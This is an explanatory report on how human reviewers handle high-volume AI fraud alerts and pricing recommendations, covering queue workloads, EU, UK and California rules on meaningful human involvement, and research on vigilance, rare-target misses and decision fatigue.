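# Human review of AI fraud alerts and pricing decisions at high volume: workload, deadlines and explanations

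## What does a human reviewer do in a fraud or pricing queue?

Banks, online shops and insurers use AI systems to judge far more cases than their staff could read. A model may estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, or recommend a discount on a pair of shoes. Most of these outputs take effect without review. In a minority of cases, a human reviewer either accepts the system's answer or replaces it. Reviewers include fraud analysts, investigators and category managers. They have many cases and little time for each, and the system is usually right, so a reviewer who simply agrees with it will look competent on most days.

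### The path of a payment

When a customer pays at an online shop, a model scores the payment for risk before the sale goes through. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked at one large online merchant in the autumn of 2019. Scores ran from 0 to 1,000. The system normally approved payments that scored below 500 (82.1% of transactions) and refused those that scored above 617 (3.2%). The scores in between formed the review band, the range whose cases go to people, which by subtraction held a little under 15% of payments. Some of the merchant's own rules also sent payments from outside the band to review. An alert is a case that a model or a rule has flagged for a person, and the review queue is the set of alerts waiting for a decision.

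An analyst who opens an alert sees the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the payment, refuse it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who researches the case further or contacts the customer to ask whether the purchase is genuine. Escalation is the most reliable choice but also the slowest. Amarasinghe and colleagues allowed ten minutes for each escalated case, while the average alert took 51 seconds when analysts could see the model's score.

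The share of orders that people review varies considerably between firms. In the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), a survey by a trade association, merchants reported screening 21% of orders by hand on average, down from 25% in 2024. The association's own members reported 8%. Across the whole survey, merchants declined 18% of the orders they screened by hand and let the rest through.

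### Why most alerts are false alarms

That proportion doesn't mean the model is bad. Suppose that one payment in 100 is fraudulent, and that a good model flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and only 5% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 payments, the model flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent ones and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. The queue then holds 5,850 alerts, of which about 15% are fraud. Honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the honest ones produces more false alerts than real ones. Merchants in the Merchant Risk Council survey said that 3.5% of the orders they accepted had turned out to be fraudulent. At that rate, only about 40% of the same model's alerts would be fraud. Automatic refusal lowers the proportion further, because it removes the most obvious fraud before it reaches the queue.

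A queue's base rate is the share of its cases that are actually fraudulent. In the 2019 merchant's review band, it was 15%. The table below applies the error rates of three professional analysts who could see the model's score to 1,000 alerts at that base rate. It excludes the few cases they escalated.

| | Analyst refuses | Analyst approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 74 (caught) | 76 (missed) | 150 |
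| Legitimate | 102 (wrongly refused) | 748 (rightly approved) | 850 |
| Total | 176 | 824 | 1,000 |

The 850 legitimate payments are the model's false alarms. The analysts cleared most of them, but they also let through about half of the fraud. They decided 822 cases correctly. A reviewer who approved every payment without reading it would have decided 850 correctly and caught no fraud, so accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer in a queue like this.

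Measuring the mistakes in money gives a fairer picture. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. They counted a wrongful refusal as a loss of 0.8 times the value, because some customers pay another way and most come back. If all payments were the same size, the analysts' mistakes in the table would cost about 310 payments' worth, compared with 450 for approving everything. On those assumptions the review is worth having, but most of the possible loss remains.

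Outside an experiment, a firm cannot fill in this table. It can count yield, the share of reviewed alerts that turn out to be real cases, but only if it finds out which ones were real. A merchant learns of a missed fraud when the cardholder disputes the charge, but it usually learns nothing about a payment it refused. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) discusses this as the problem of selective labels, because a purchase can only prove fraudulent if somebody lets it proceed. The 74 frauds caught and the 102 customers turned away therefore look alike in the merchant's records. About two-thirds of merchants in the Merchant Risk Council survey estimate that they wrongly refuse between 2% and 10% of orders, but they mostly cannot observe these errors.

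### How money-laundering review differs

Anti-money-laundering teams also work through queues of alerts, and some of the best recent evidence on reviewers comes from them. A fraud specialist quoted in O'Reilly's *Anti–Money Laundering and Compliance* points out that money launderers may also be fraudsters and often use the same tactics to hide. However, reviewing money-laundering alerts is a rather different job from reviewing fraud alerts.

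At the Singapore bank OCBC, a model looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* that in December 2025 the model scored 20,000 to 30,000 customers a week, of whom analysts could investigate about 100. The bank set the alert threshold high enough to fit that capacity. Of the alerts, 89% were real cases, compared with 61% under the older system of fixed rules, so the analysts spent most of their time on real cases, unlike reviewers of the merchant's queue. However, roughly one mule in five scored below the threshold. That estimate is based only on customers whose cases had already been reviewed, so the true share may be higher.

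The pace also differs. OCBC had three full-time analysts on these alerts, which works out at more than an hour per case if the alerts filled their week. A review may lead to a suspicious activity report to the authorities, which a US bank must file within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one, according to official guidance from 2008 quoted in Compliance Cohort's *SAR Filing Deadline*. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the US regulators' manual for bank examiners, describes a process in which a person or system raises an alert, staff investigate it, and the bank decides whether to report, files any report, and keeps watching if the activity continues. The bank must not tell the customer that it has filed a report, as The Law Brigade's *Regulatory Obligations Every Compliance Officer Should Understand About Suspicious Activity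 Reporting* stresses, so an investigator who suspects the customer has to be much more careful than a fraud analyst, who can ring the customer and ask outright about the payment.

Regulators also look at the size of a bank's queue. A merchant that is short of analysts can narrow its review band and accept the losses, but FFIEC tells examiners that a bank should not tailor the volume of alerts and investigations solely to its existing staff. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Alert Review, Case Investigation, and STR or SAR Decision Making* (2022) likewise calls for a process that is "adequately staffed and free of bottlenecks". Results from money-laundering teams therefore apply mainly to long investigations with a high yield, and should be applied with care to decisions that take less than a minute.

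### The path of a price

In pricing, the system's decision often takes effect unless a person changes it. Zalando, a fashion retailer that sells in 25 European markets, has about 600,000 products to price at any time, according to *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026). *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes the ordinary weekly process. A model forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts. A second program then picks the discount, between 0% and 70%, that is predicted to earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. The program must also stay within limits, such as a cap on how much a price may change from one week to the next.

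Category managers, each responsible for one part of the range, can propose a different discount from the one the system recommends. A human decision that departs from the system's recommendation is called an override. At Zalando, an override can only lower the price, and it applies the same discount in every country. Pricing managers then approve or reject the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall discount level suits the country's targets but do not examine individual prices. In the period Huelden and colleagues studied, overrides made up about 7% of daily prices but 15% of revenue, so the overridden products tended to bring in more revenue than others.

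In other arrangements, the person decides prices for a whole product range or for a single customer. For sales events such as Black Friday, Zalando built a system that calculates several complete sets of discounts. For each product, it maximises long-term profit plus α times the event's revenue, where α is a weight that managers choose. A higher α brings deeper discounts and more revenue now, but less profit later. The manager compares the forecasts for different values of α and picks one, which changes prices across the whole range. *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, 2023) examines single-customer pricing at an aluminium retailer, where a salesperson quotes a price with a model's recommendation on the screen.

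Some software can also accept its own recommendations on the user's behalf. RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, agreed to limit automatic acceptance in a settlement proposed by the U.S. Department of Justice. According to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*, automatic acceptance must depend on parameters the user has set, and RealPage may not require anyone to accept a recommended price.

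Price reviews are usually less urgent than fraud reviews because there is seldom a payment waiting. But it is harder to tell afterwards whether the reviewer or the system was right. A payment is either fraudulent or not, even if the merchant never finds out, while a price is only better or worse than another price, and nobody can see how the same product would have sold at that other price at the same moment.

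### What a person can add

A reviewer contributes most clearly by finding a fact the system lacks. For example, a phone call to the cardholder can settle a case when rereading it would not help. Leitão and colleagues add that people learn quickly from a few examples and can draw on experience that nobody has turned into data. Zalando's category managers follow fashions that change faster than the sales figures used in the forecast. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer estimated that their model would price most quotes more profitably than the salespeople, but that the salespeople would do better on unusual or complex ones.

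Firms also want someone to be accountable for the outcome. Birr and colleagues say people should stay in charge of sales pricing for reasons of financial accountability, and at OCBC trained analysts make the final decision on a customer. But the accountable person may not have judged each case. A pricing manager who approves a batch of several thousand discounts is responsible for their total effect, but may not have formed a view on any one of them.

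A reviewer who has only the model's own inputs can add much less. The analysts at the 2019 merchant caught about 49% of the fraud in the review band whether or not they could see the score, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model and the analysts were relying on the same signals. Reviewers who see the score may also count evidence twice, for example by treating a high score and an address mismatch as separate reasons to refuse a payment when the mismatch had already raised the score. A person can still catch a plain error in the data, or weigh the same facts more sensibly in an unusual case. But a firm that wants independent judgment has to give its reviewers an independent source of information and time to use it.

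### Workload, deadline and explanation

A firm decides how many cases each reviewer must handle, the deadline for reviewing them, and what happens to a case that nobody reaches in time. It also decides what explanation of the score or price to show on the reviewer's screen.

Workload, deadlines and explanations affect one another. At the 2019 merchant, reviewers took an average of 51 seconds per alert when the screen showed only the score, and 67 seconds when it also showed one kind of feature attribution, a list of the inputs that had moved the score most. For 1,000 alerts, that is the difference between about 14 hours of work and nearly 19. A firm that adds such a list without adding staff will have a longer queue and more cases that run out of time, unless it sends fewer cases to people. If it shortens the deadline instead, reviewers have less time to read the explanation, and a ten-minute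 escalation may no longer fit. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says AI agents have halved the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). A bank in that position can give its analysts more time for each case or send them twice as many.

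## What does the law ask of a human reviewer?

A firm's choices about workload, deadlines and screens also affect whether its reviews count legally. EU and UK data protection law and California's privacy rules impose special duties on firms when a machine makes an important decision alone. A firm can avoid those duties if a person takes a real part in the decision, so disputes tend to be about how real that part was. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and a firm can't take a system out of that class by adding a reviewer. None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or a minimum rate of overrides.

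### Which fraud and pricing systems are high-risk?

*Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the high-risk uses relevant here. They include AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, except when it is used to detect financial fraud, and AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The list does not include retail pricing or motor or home insurance. The high-risk rules therefore don't cover the merchant's payment queue or Zalando's weekly discounts.

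The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain which AI systems count as high-risk. *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, adds some detail on insurance. The table combines the two.

| Use of AI | High-risk? | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes | Covers access to loans, housing, electricity and similar essentials, but not margin trading or premium credit cards |
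| Detecting financial fraud | No | Fraud detection must be the main purpose; a lender may still use the output in a credit assessment |
| Detecting money laundering | Usually no | High-risk if the same system also assesses creditworthiness |
| Pricing a loan | Not by itself | High-risk if one integrated system assesses the borrower and sets the price |
| Risk assessment or pricing for life and health insurance | Yes | No exception for fraud detection, unless it is a separate system |
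| Managing insurance claims | No | Only if the system does nothing else on the list |

Some systems on the list are not classed as high-risk because they perform only a narrow or preparatory task. That exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as credit scoring does. An employee's sign-off does not exempt a system either. In its passage on employment, the Commission treats a decision as the system's even where a person formally takes it "but significantly relies on the output". The same reasoning would apply to a loan officer's decision. The Commission would, however, exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, as long as the official reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

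Annex III may also cover tools that a firm uses to manage its reviewers. AI that monitors and evaluates workers, or allocates tasks according to their individual behaviour, is high-risk. A bank that uses AI to rate its fraud analysts, or to route alerts to them by track record, could have a high-risk system in an otherwise exempt operation.

All of this is the European Commission's reading of the Act. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

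### When do the rules apply?

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management.

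The Omnibus also exempts a private firm's credit model from the high-risk rules if the model is on the market or in use before December 2027, unless its design changes significantly after that date. Lenders retrain their models often, so how many stay exempt may depend on whether retraining counts as such a change.

Article 4 already requires every firm that uses AI at work, including in a fraud queue, to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus softened this duty too, and a firm does not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

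### What must oversight consist of?

Article 14 of the AI Act covers the design of high-risk AI systems and applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it in any particular case. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

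Article 26 applies to the deployer, the firm that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them.

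The law regulates review time only indirectly. A lender whose staff have too little time to interpret a score would struggle to show that it supports them or that their oversight is effective. But Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and a lender would surely cite that to defend a heavy caseload. No court can decide whether that defence holds until the rules apply.

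### When is a score itself the decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers fraud systems as well as credit scoring. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

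The Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling in SCHUFA (C-634/21) made it harder to stay outside Article 22 by having somebody approve whatever the system recommends. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

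The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender generally would not know how the agency had reached the score. The agency would know but would not have to explain it to the applicant.

The ruling leaves open how much reliance is too much. It concerned credit, but its reasoning could extend to a company that sells fraud scores to banks, if the banks close nearly every account above a certain score. It probably doesn't extend to a shop that declines one order for shoes, because the effect on the customer is too small.

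### What explanation is the customer owed?

Article 15 of the GDPR gives a person subject to an automated decision under Article 22 the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data.

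The Court suggested that a company might meet that standard by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender could say, for instance, that the applicant would have passed with one missed payment instead of three. A complex formula does not meet the standard, and neither does a detailed account of every step in the calculation. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

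If a person really made the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and the customer's claim to an explanation of the model's logic is much weaker. Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap. When a firm bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output, the customer can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if a person took the decision. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but the right depends on the high-risk classification rules, which start in December 2027. Because fraud detection is not high-risk, a customer whose account an analyst freezes after a careful review may have neither right, though they can still ask for a copy of their personal data.

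In the UK, a firm that makes a significant decision solely by machine should offer simple ways to get an explanation, express a view, ask for human intervention and challenge the result, according to *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator.

### How do the UK and California define human involvement?

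The UK moved away from the EU's approach through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the old law prohibited most significant automated decisions, while the new law generally permits them with safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

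The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, but the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026), gives a fairly demanding account of it. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and the reviewer needs the discretion and authority to change the decision. The reviewer also needs suitable training in the system's logic, limits and risks, and must understand the data and factors behind the decision. These requirements apply to every decision the firm makes about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The firm should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

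The same guidance helps identify which decisions are significant. Freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud can be significant because it affects the customer's finances. Dynamic pricing may also be significant if it affects a person's choices, but a discount that every shopper receives is not a decision about a person. The system is also not making the decision when software only applies a simple rule that someone has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts.

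Most of the ICO's view of reviewers dates back to at least 2019, when it warned that they should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation and needed the "authority and competence" to go against it. Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* summarises another point from that year, that a decision becomes solely automated if the recommendation is too hard to interpret, however conscientious the reviewer is. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) still refers to evidence that firms implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

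California's rules apply when a business makes a significant decision, such as whether to grant a loan, using technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* reports that the state privacy agency approved the rules in July 2025. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part of the rules, which includes notices to consumers and a right to opt out.

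A business does not have these duties if a person is properly involved in the decision. According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, that person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Both tests require authority and competence, but they differ on what information the reviewer must consider. In California, a reviewer who looks only at the score fails the test whenever other relevant information exists. The ICO asks reviewers to consider the data behind the decision, which might be only the model's inputs. The 2019 merchant's experience suggests that reviewers limited to those inputs may have little to add. The ICO is stricter about timing and records, which California's three-part definition does not mention.

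### Forty seconds a case

Suppose a reviewer at a bank checks proposed account freezes, which are significant decisions. The reviewer spends an average of 40 seconds on each case, has the power to override the system, and does so in 0.5% of cases. In a seven-hour day, the reviewer handles 630 cases and overrides the system about three times.

| Requirement | Status | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
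| A person handles every case | Met | Nothing further, provided that no cases skip the queue |
| Authority to change the result | Met on paper | Whether an override needs a manager's approval or counts against the reviewer's targets |
| Review before the decision takes effect | Unknown | Whether the account stays open until the reviewer decides |
| Competence and training | Unknown | Whether the reviewer can explain what the score means and where it tends to fail |
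| Attention to the relevant information | Doubtful | What the screen shows, and what the reviewer opens before deciding |
| Real influence on the outcome | Doubtful | How often the system is wrong, and which cases the reviewer overrides |

A review time of forty seconds does not by itself show that a review was inadequate. The analysts at the 2019 merchant took only slightly longer per alert, and they clearly disagreed with some of the model's flags. A payment has a few fields to check, but deciding whether to freeze an account may require reading months of transactions, which nobody can do properly in forty seconds.

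The average could also hide large differences in review time. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on 95 cases out of 100 and seven minutes on each of the other five also averages 40 seconds. That may be a sensible way to work, but the ICO applies its criteria to every decision, so the bank would still have to defend the 95 quick reviews.

The override rate is even harder to interpret without knowing how often the system is wrong. Out of 10,000 cases, this reviewer overrides 50. If the system is wrong in 60 of them, the reviewer may have missed only 10 mistakes, but if it is wrong in 1,000, the reviewer has missed at least 950. A firm can estimate the error rate with seeded cases, which are test cases whose answers it already knows. Until it has that estimate, a very low override rate is a reasonable ground for suspicion. ADGM, a financial free zone in Abu Dhabi, tells firms in its guidance to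 analyse how often and why reviewers accept or reject the system's output, and to flag it when reviewers routinely agree.

On these facts alone, the bank would be unwise to rely on the review to keep it outside the rules on automated decisions. In the UK, if it is not using sensitive data, it can fairly easily take the cautious course of treating the freezes as automated and offering the safeguards. In the EU, it would also need one of the three grounds in Article 22. A 99.5% rate of agreement resembles the pattern in SCHUFA, where a low score nearly always meant refusal, although high agreement can also mean that the reviewer reached the same answer independently.

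### Do these duties shift the blame to reviewers?

Some critics think such requirements do more harm than good. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. In Green's view, the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable and let the agencies and vendors responsible for them avoid accountability. Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control.

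The bank's reviewer fits that description rather well. The reviewer is on record as approving 627 of the system's recommendations in a day. If one proves disastrous, a manager can blame the reviewer, whose name is on the file, even though the manager chose the caseload.

The legal duties fall on the employer. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the deployer must ensure that reviewers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under the GDPR, the organisation, not its junior staff, is normally responsible for an unlawful decision. Giving a reviewer only 40 seconds per case is therefore evidence against the bank. Because reviewers need authority, the work may also shift to more senior staff. According to another article in the National Law Review, this will probably happen under California's rules.

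I see no reason to doubt that reply as an account of legal liability, but it is weaker as an account of what happens at work, because these rules do not stop a firm from disciplining a reviewer for a mistake that its own caseload made likely. The reply is weakest for fraud teams, because Article 26 does not apply to fraud detection and the AI Act gives those reviewers no equivalent guarantee of training and support. Reviewers of credit decisions must wait until December 2027 for that guarantee. The reply also does not refute Green's factual claim. If people cannot spot the system's mistakes at the pace needed to keep up with the queue, making the employer responsible for their training will not make the review work.

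## How do volume and repetition change a reviewer's judgment?

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied versions of the question of whether people can spot a system's mistakes as fast as cases arrive. The problem is usually called "alert fatigue", a term that covers several things. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of how analysts screen warnings of cyberattacks, defines fatigue as the point when one or more measures pass a limit that suits the site. The measures include the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious and the fall in their accuracy since the start of the shift. Because any of these measures can pass its limit, a manager who learns only that a team has alert fatigue doesn't know what to change.

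At least five effects can make reviews worse as cases accumulate. They have different causes, so a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

| Effect | What changes | What brings it on |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of vigilance | Attention lapses | Time on a monotonous task without a break |
| Rare-target misses | The reviewer searches less and wants stronger evidence before raising an alarm | Very few real cases among those reviewed |
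| Decision fatigue | The reviewer falls back on easy or habitual answers | Many demanding decisions since the last rest |
| Habituation | Checks become lighter and approval more frequent | Weeks or months of similar cases that caused no trouble |
| Automation bias | The reviewer accepts a wrong output | A machine's recommendation, even on the first case of the day |

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, airports, software teams and laboratories. There seems to be no public data on how fraud or money-laundering analysts' accuracy changes over a shift or with caseload. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system, therefore relies on assumptions. Its simulated analyst takes a median of six minutes per case and refuses 85% of flagged fraudulent payments when a criminal has taken over the account, but only 55% when a criminal has tricked the customer into paying.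 The paper warns that all its results about team capacity depend on these figures.

### Does attention fade during a shift?

Radar operators in the Second World War detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then asked air force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Some attribute it to overload, because sustained attention is tiring, and others to underload, because a dull task lets the mind wander.

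An observer who missed the jump in Mackworth's test had no second chance to see it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening is different because the image stays in view until the expert moves on. A fraud alert also stays on the screen, at least until its deadline.

The largest field study of screening found no loss of vigilance. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the decisions of 360 experts who read the mammograms (breast X-rays) of more than a million women in England. The experts took a median of 36 seconds per woman and a mean of 69, which is similar to the pace of the fraud analysts at the 2019 merchant. Some read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which would take most experts over two hours. The share of cancers they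 detected did not change over that time, and they raised fewer false alarms. They called back 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th case. The average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

Easier cases late in the session do not explain this pattern. In one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both called back fewer women as they went on.

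Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts' threshold rose, so that they wanted stronger signs of cancer before calling a woman back. A higher threshold can also mean missing more cancers. In an earlier Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers found also fell, by 5%. A fraud analyst whose threshold rose during the morning would turn away fewer honest customers but might also approve more fraud, depending on how much of it was among the borderline cases.

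The English experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks, which a fraud analyst with a payment deadline often can't do. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners that found little sign of vigilance declining over time at low and medium workloads, but did find a decline at high workload. The English result is therefore more reassuring for a fraud team with time to spare than for one with a backlog.

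Major errors may also become more common late in very long shifts. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Of their reports from the last two hours, 2% needed major corrections, compared with 1% earlier. A much larger study, of 2.9 million examinations, linked both longer shifts and higher volumes to more major discrepancies. These correlations don't establish whether the radiologists had stopped paying attention, were making poorer decisions or simply received harder cases late in the shift.

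### Why do reviewers miss rare cases?

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

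One reason for misses is that people look at fewer objects before they give up. They also become more reluctant to report a target, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays. Some misses may be errors in responding more than in seeing, because a person who has answered "nothing there" hundreds of times may give the same answer again too soon, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

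Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that breast-screening readers missed cancers when 1% of cases had cancer, but found the same cancers when 50% did. Low motivation probably doesn't explain this, because the readers thought the 1% condition was their real job and knew that the 50% condition was an experiment. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, rarity did not increase misses even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

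Fraud is much more common in a typical review queue than real targets are in cancer screening or airport baggage checks. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in those two settings well below 1%. Real cases made up 15% of the 2019 merchant's review band and 89% of the money-mule alerts at OCBC. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people missed 40% or more of targets, but at a prevalence of 10% or below. Rarity is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the merchant's analysts missed half of the fraud.

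The effect is a greater threat when reviewers must catch the system's own mistakes. If a bank's model proposes account freezes and is wrong once in 200 cases, wrongful freezes are about as rare as the targets in these experiments. A new type of fraud may also be rare in a queue full of familiar ones. But the experiments test visual search, while fraud analysts mostly read fields and account histories, so the size of the effect could be quite different for them. Nobody seems to have measured it.

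### Do people decide worse after many decisions?

The most famous evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. In a 2011 study, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings and found that the share of favourable ones fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. They suggested that tired judges may have fallen back on the easier decision, which was to refuse.

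Critics soon questioned whether the order of cases was random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last. The original researchers replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation.

*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) offers a different explanation. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for refusals. If a judge avoided starting cases that would run past the break, the last cases before it would be mostly refusals, even if the judge were never tired. With five minutes left, about 46% of refusals would fit, but only 12% of favourable rulings. Glöckner simulated such a judge and found a decline in favourable rulings similar in size to the original study's. The explanation assumes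 that judges can roughly guess how long the next case will take, which the original researchers dispute. Without that assumption, the simulation still produced a decline, but only after Glöckner dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study had, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before.

The effect was also suspiciously large. A test across 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants found almost no effect of mental depletion. *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, an article in Nautilus, argues that psychologists should dismiss the parole result because no psychological mechanism could produce an effect that large. Legal writers still cite the result as a reason to give judges AI tools. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou warns against using it this way.

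A fraud team could easily produce the same illusion. If analysts leave complicated alerts until after lunch, and those alerts more often turn out to be fraud, the refusal rate will fall before lunch and rise afterwards. The manager may blame exhaustion for a pattern caused by analysts planning their work sensibly.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, designed a test that avoids much of this trouble. They studied 231,076 calls taken by 174 nurses on Sweden's medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just started, and both groups take calls from the same pool of patients. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5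 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and about four calls for the afternoon nurses.

If decision fatigue affected their ratings, the morning nurses should have chosen their own most common rating more often, or given higher ratings to be safe. They did neither to any meaningful degree. Comparing calls just before and just after a break produced the same result. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

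Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. A simpler analysis would have led to the opposite conclusion because of this difference, but Andersson and colleagues think it probably arises because different patients call at night. Their study is limited to one organisation, whose nurses use software that guides their questions. It also measured whether ratings shifted, but didn't check whether they were correct.

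In finance, Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, studied 26,501 loan applications at a major bank and found that credit officers approved fewer at midday than early or late in the day. They estimated that the bank would have collected an extra $509,023 in one month if officers had approved loans at the early-morning rate all day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which analysts became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb as they issued more forecasts in a day. In medicine, *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites evidence that doctors prescribe more antibiotics and opioids later in the day.

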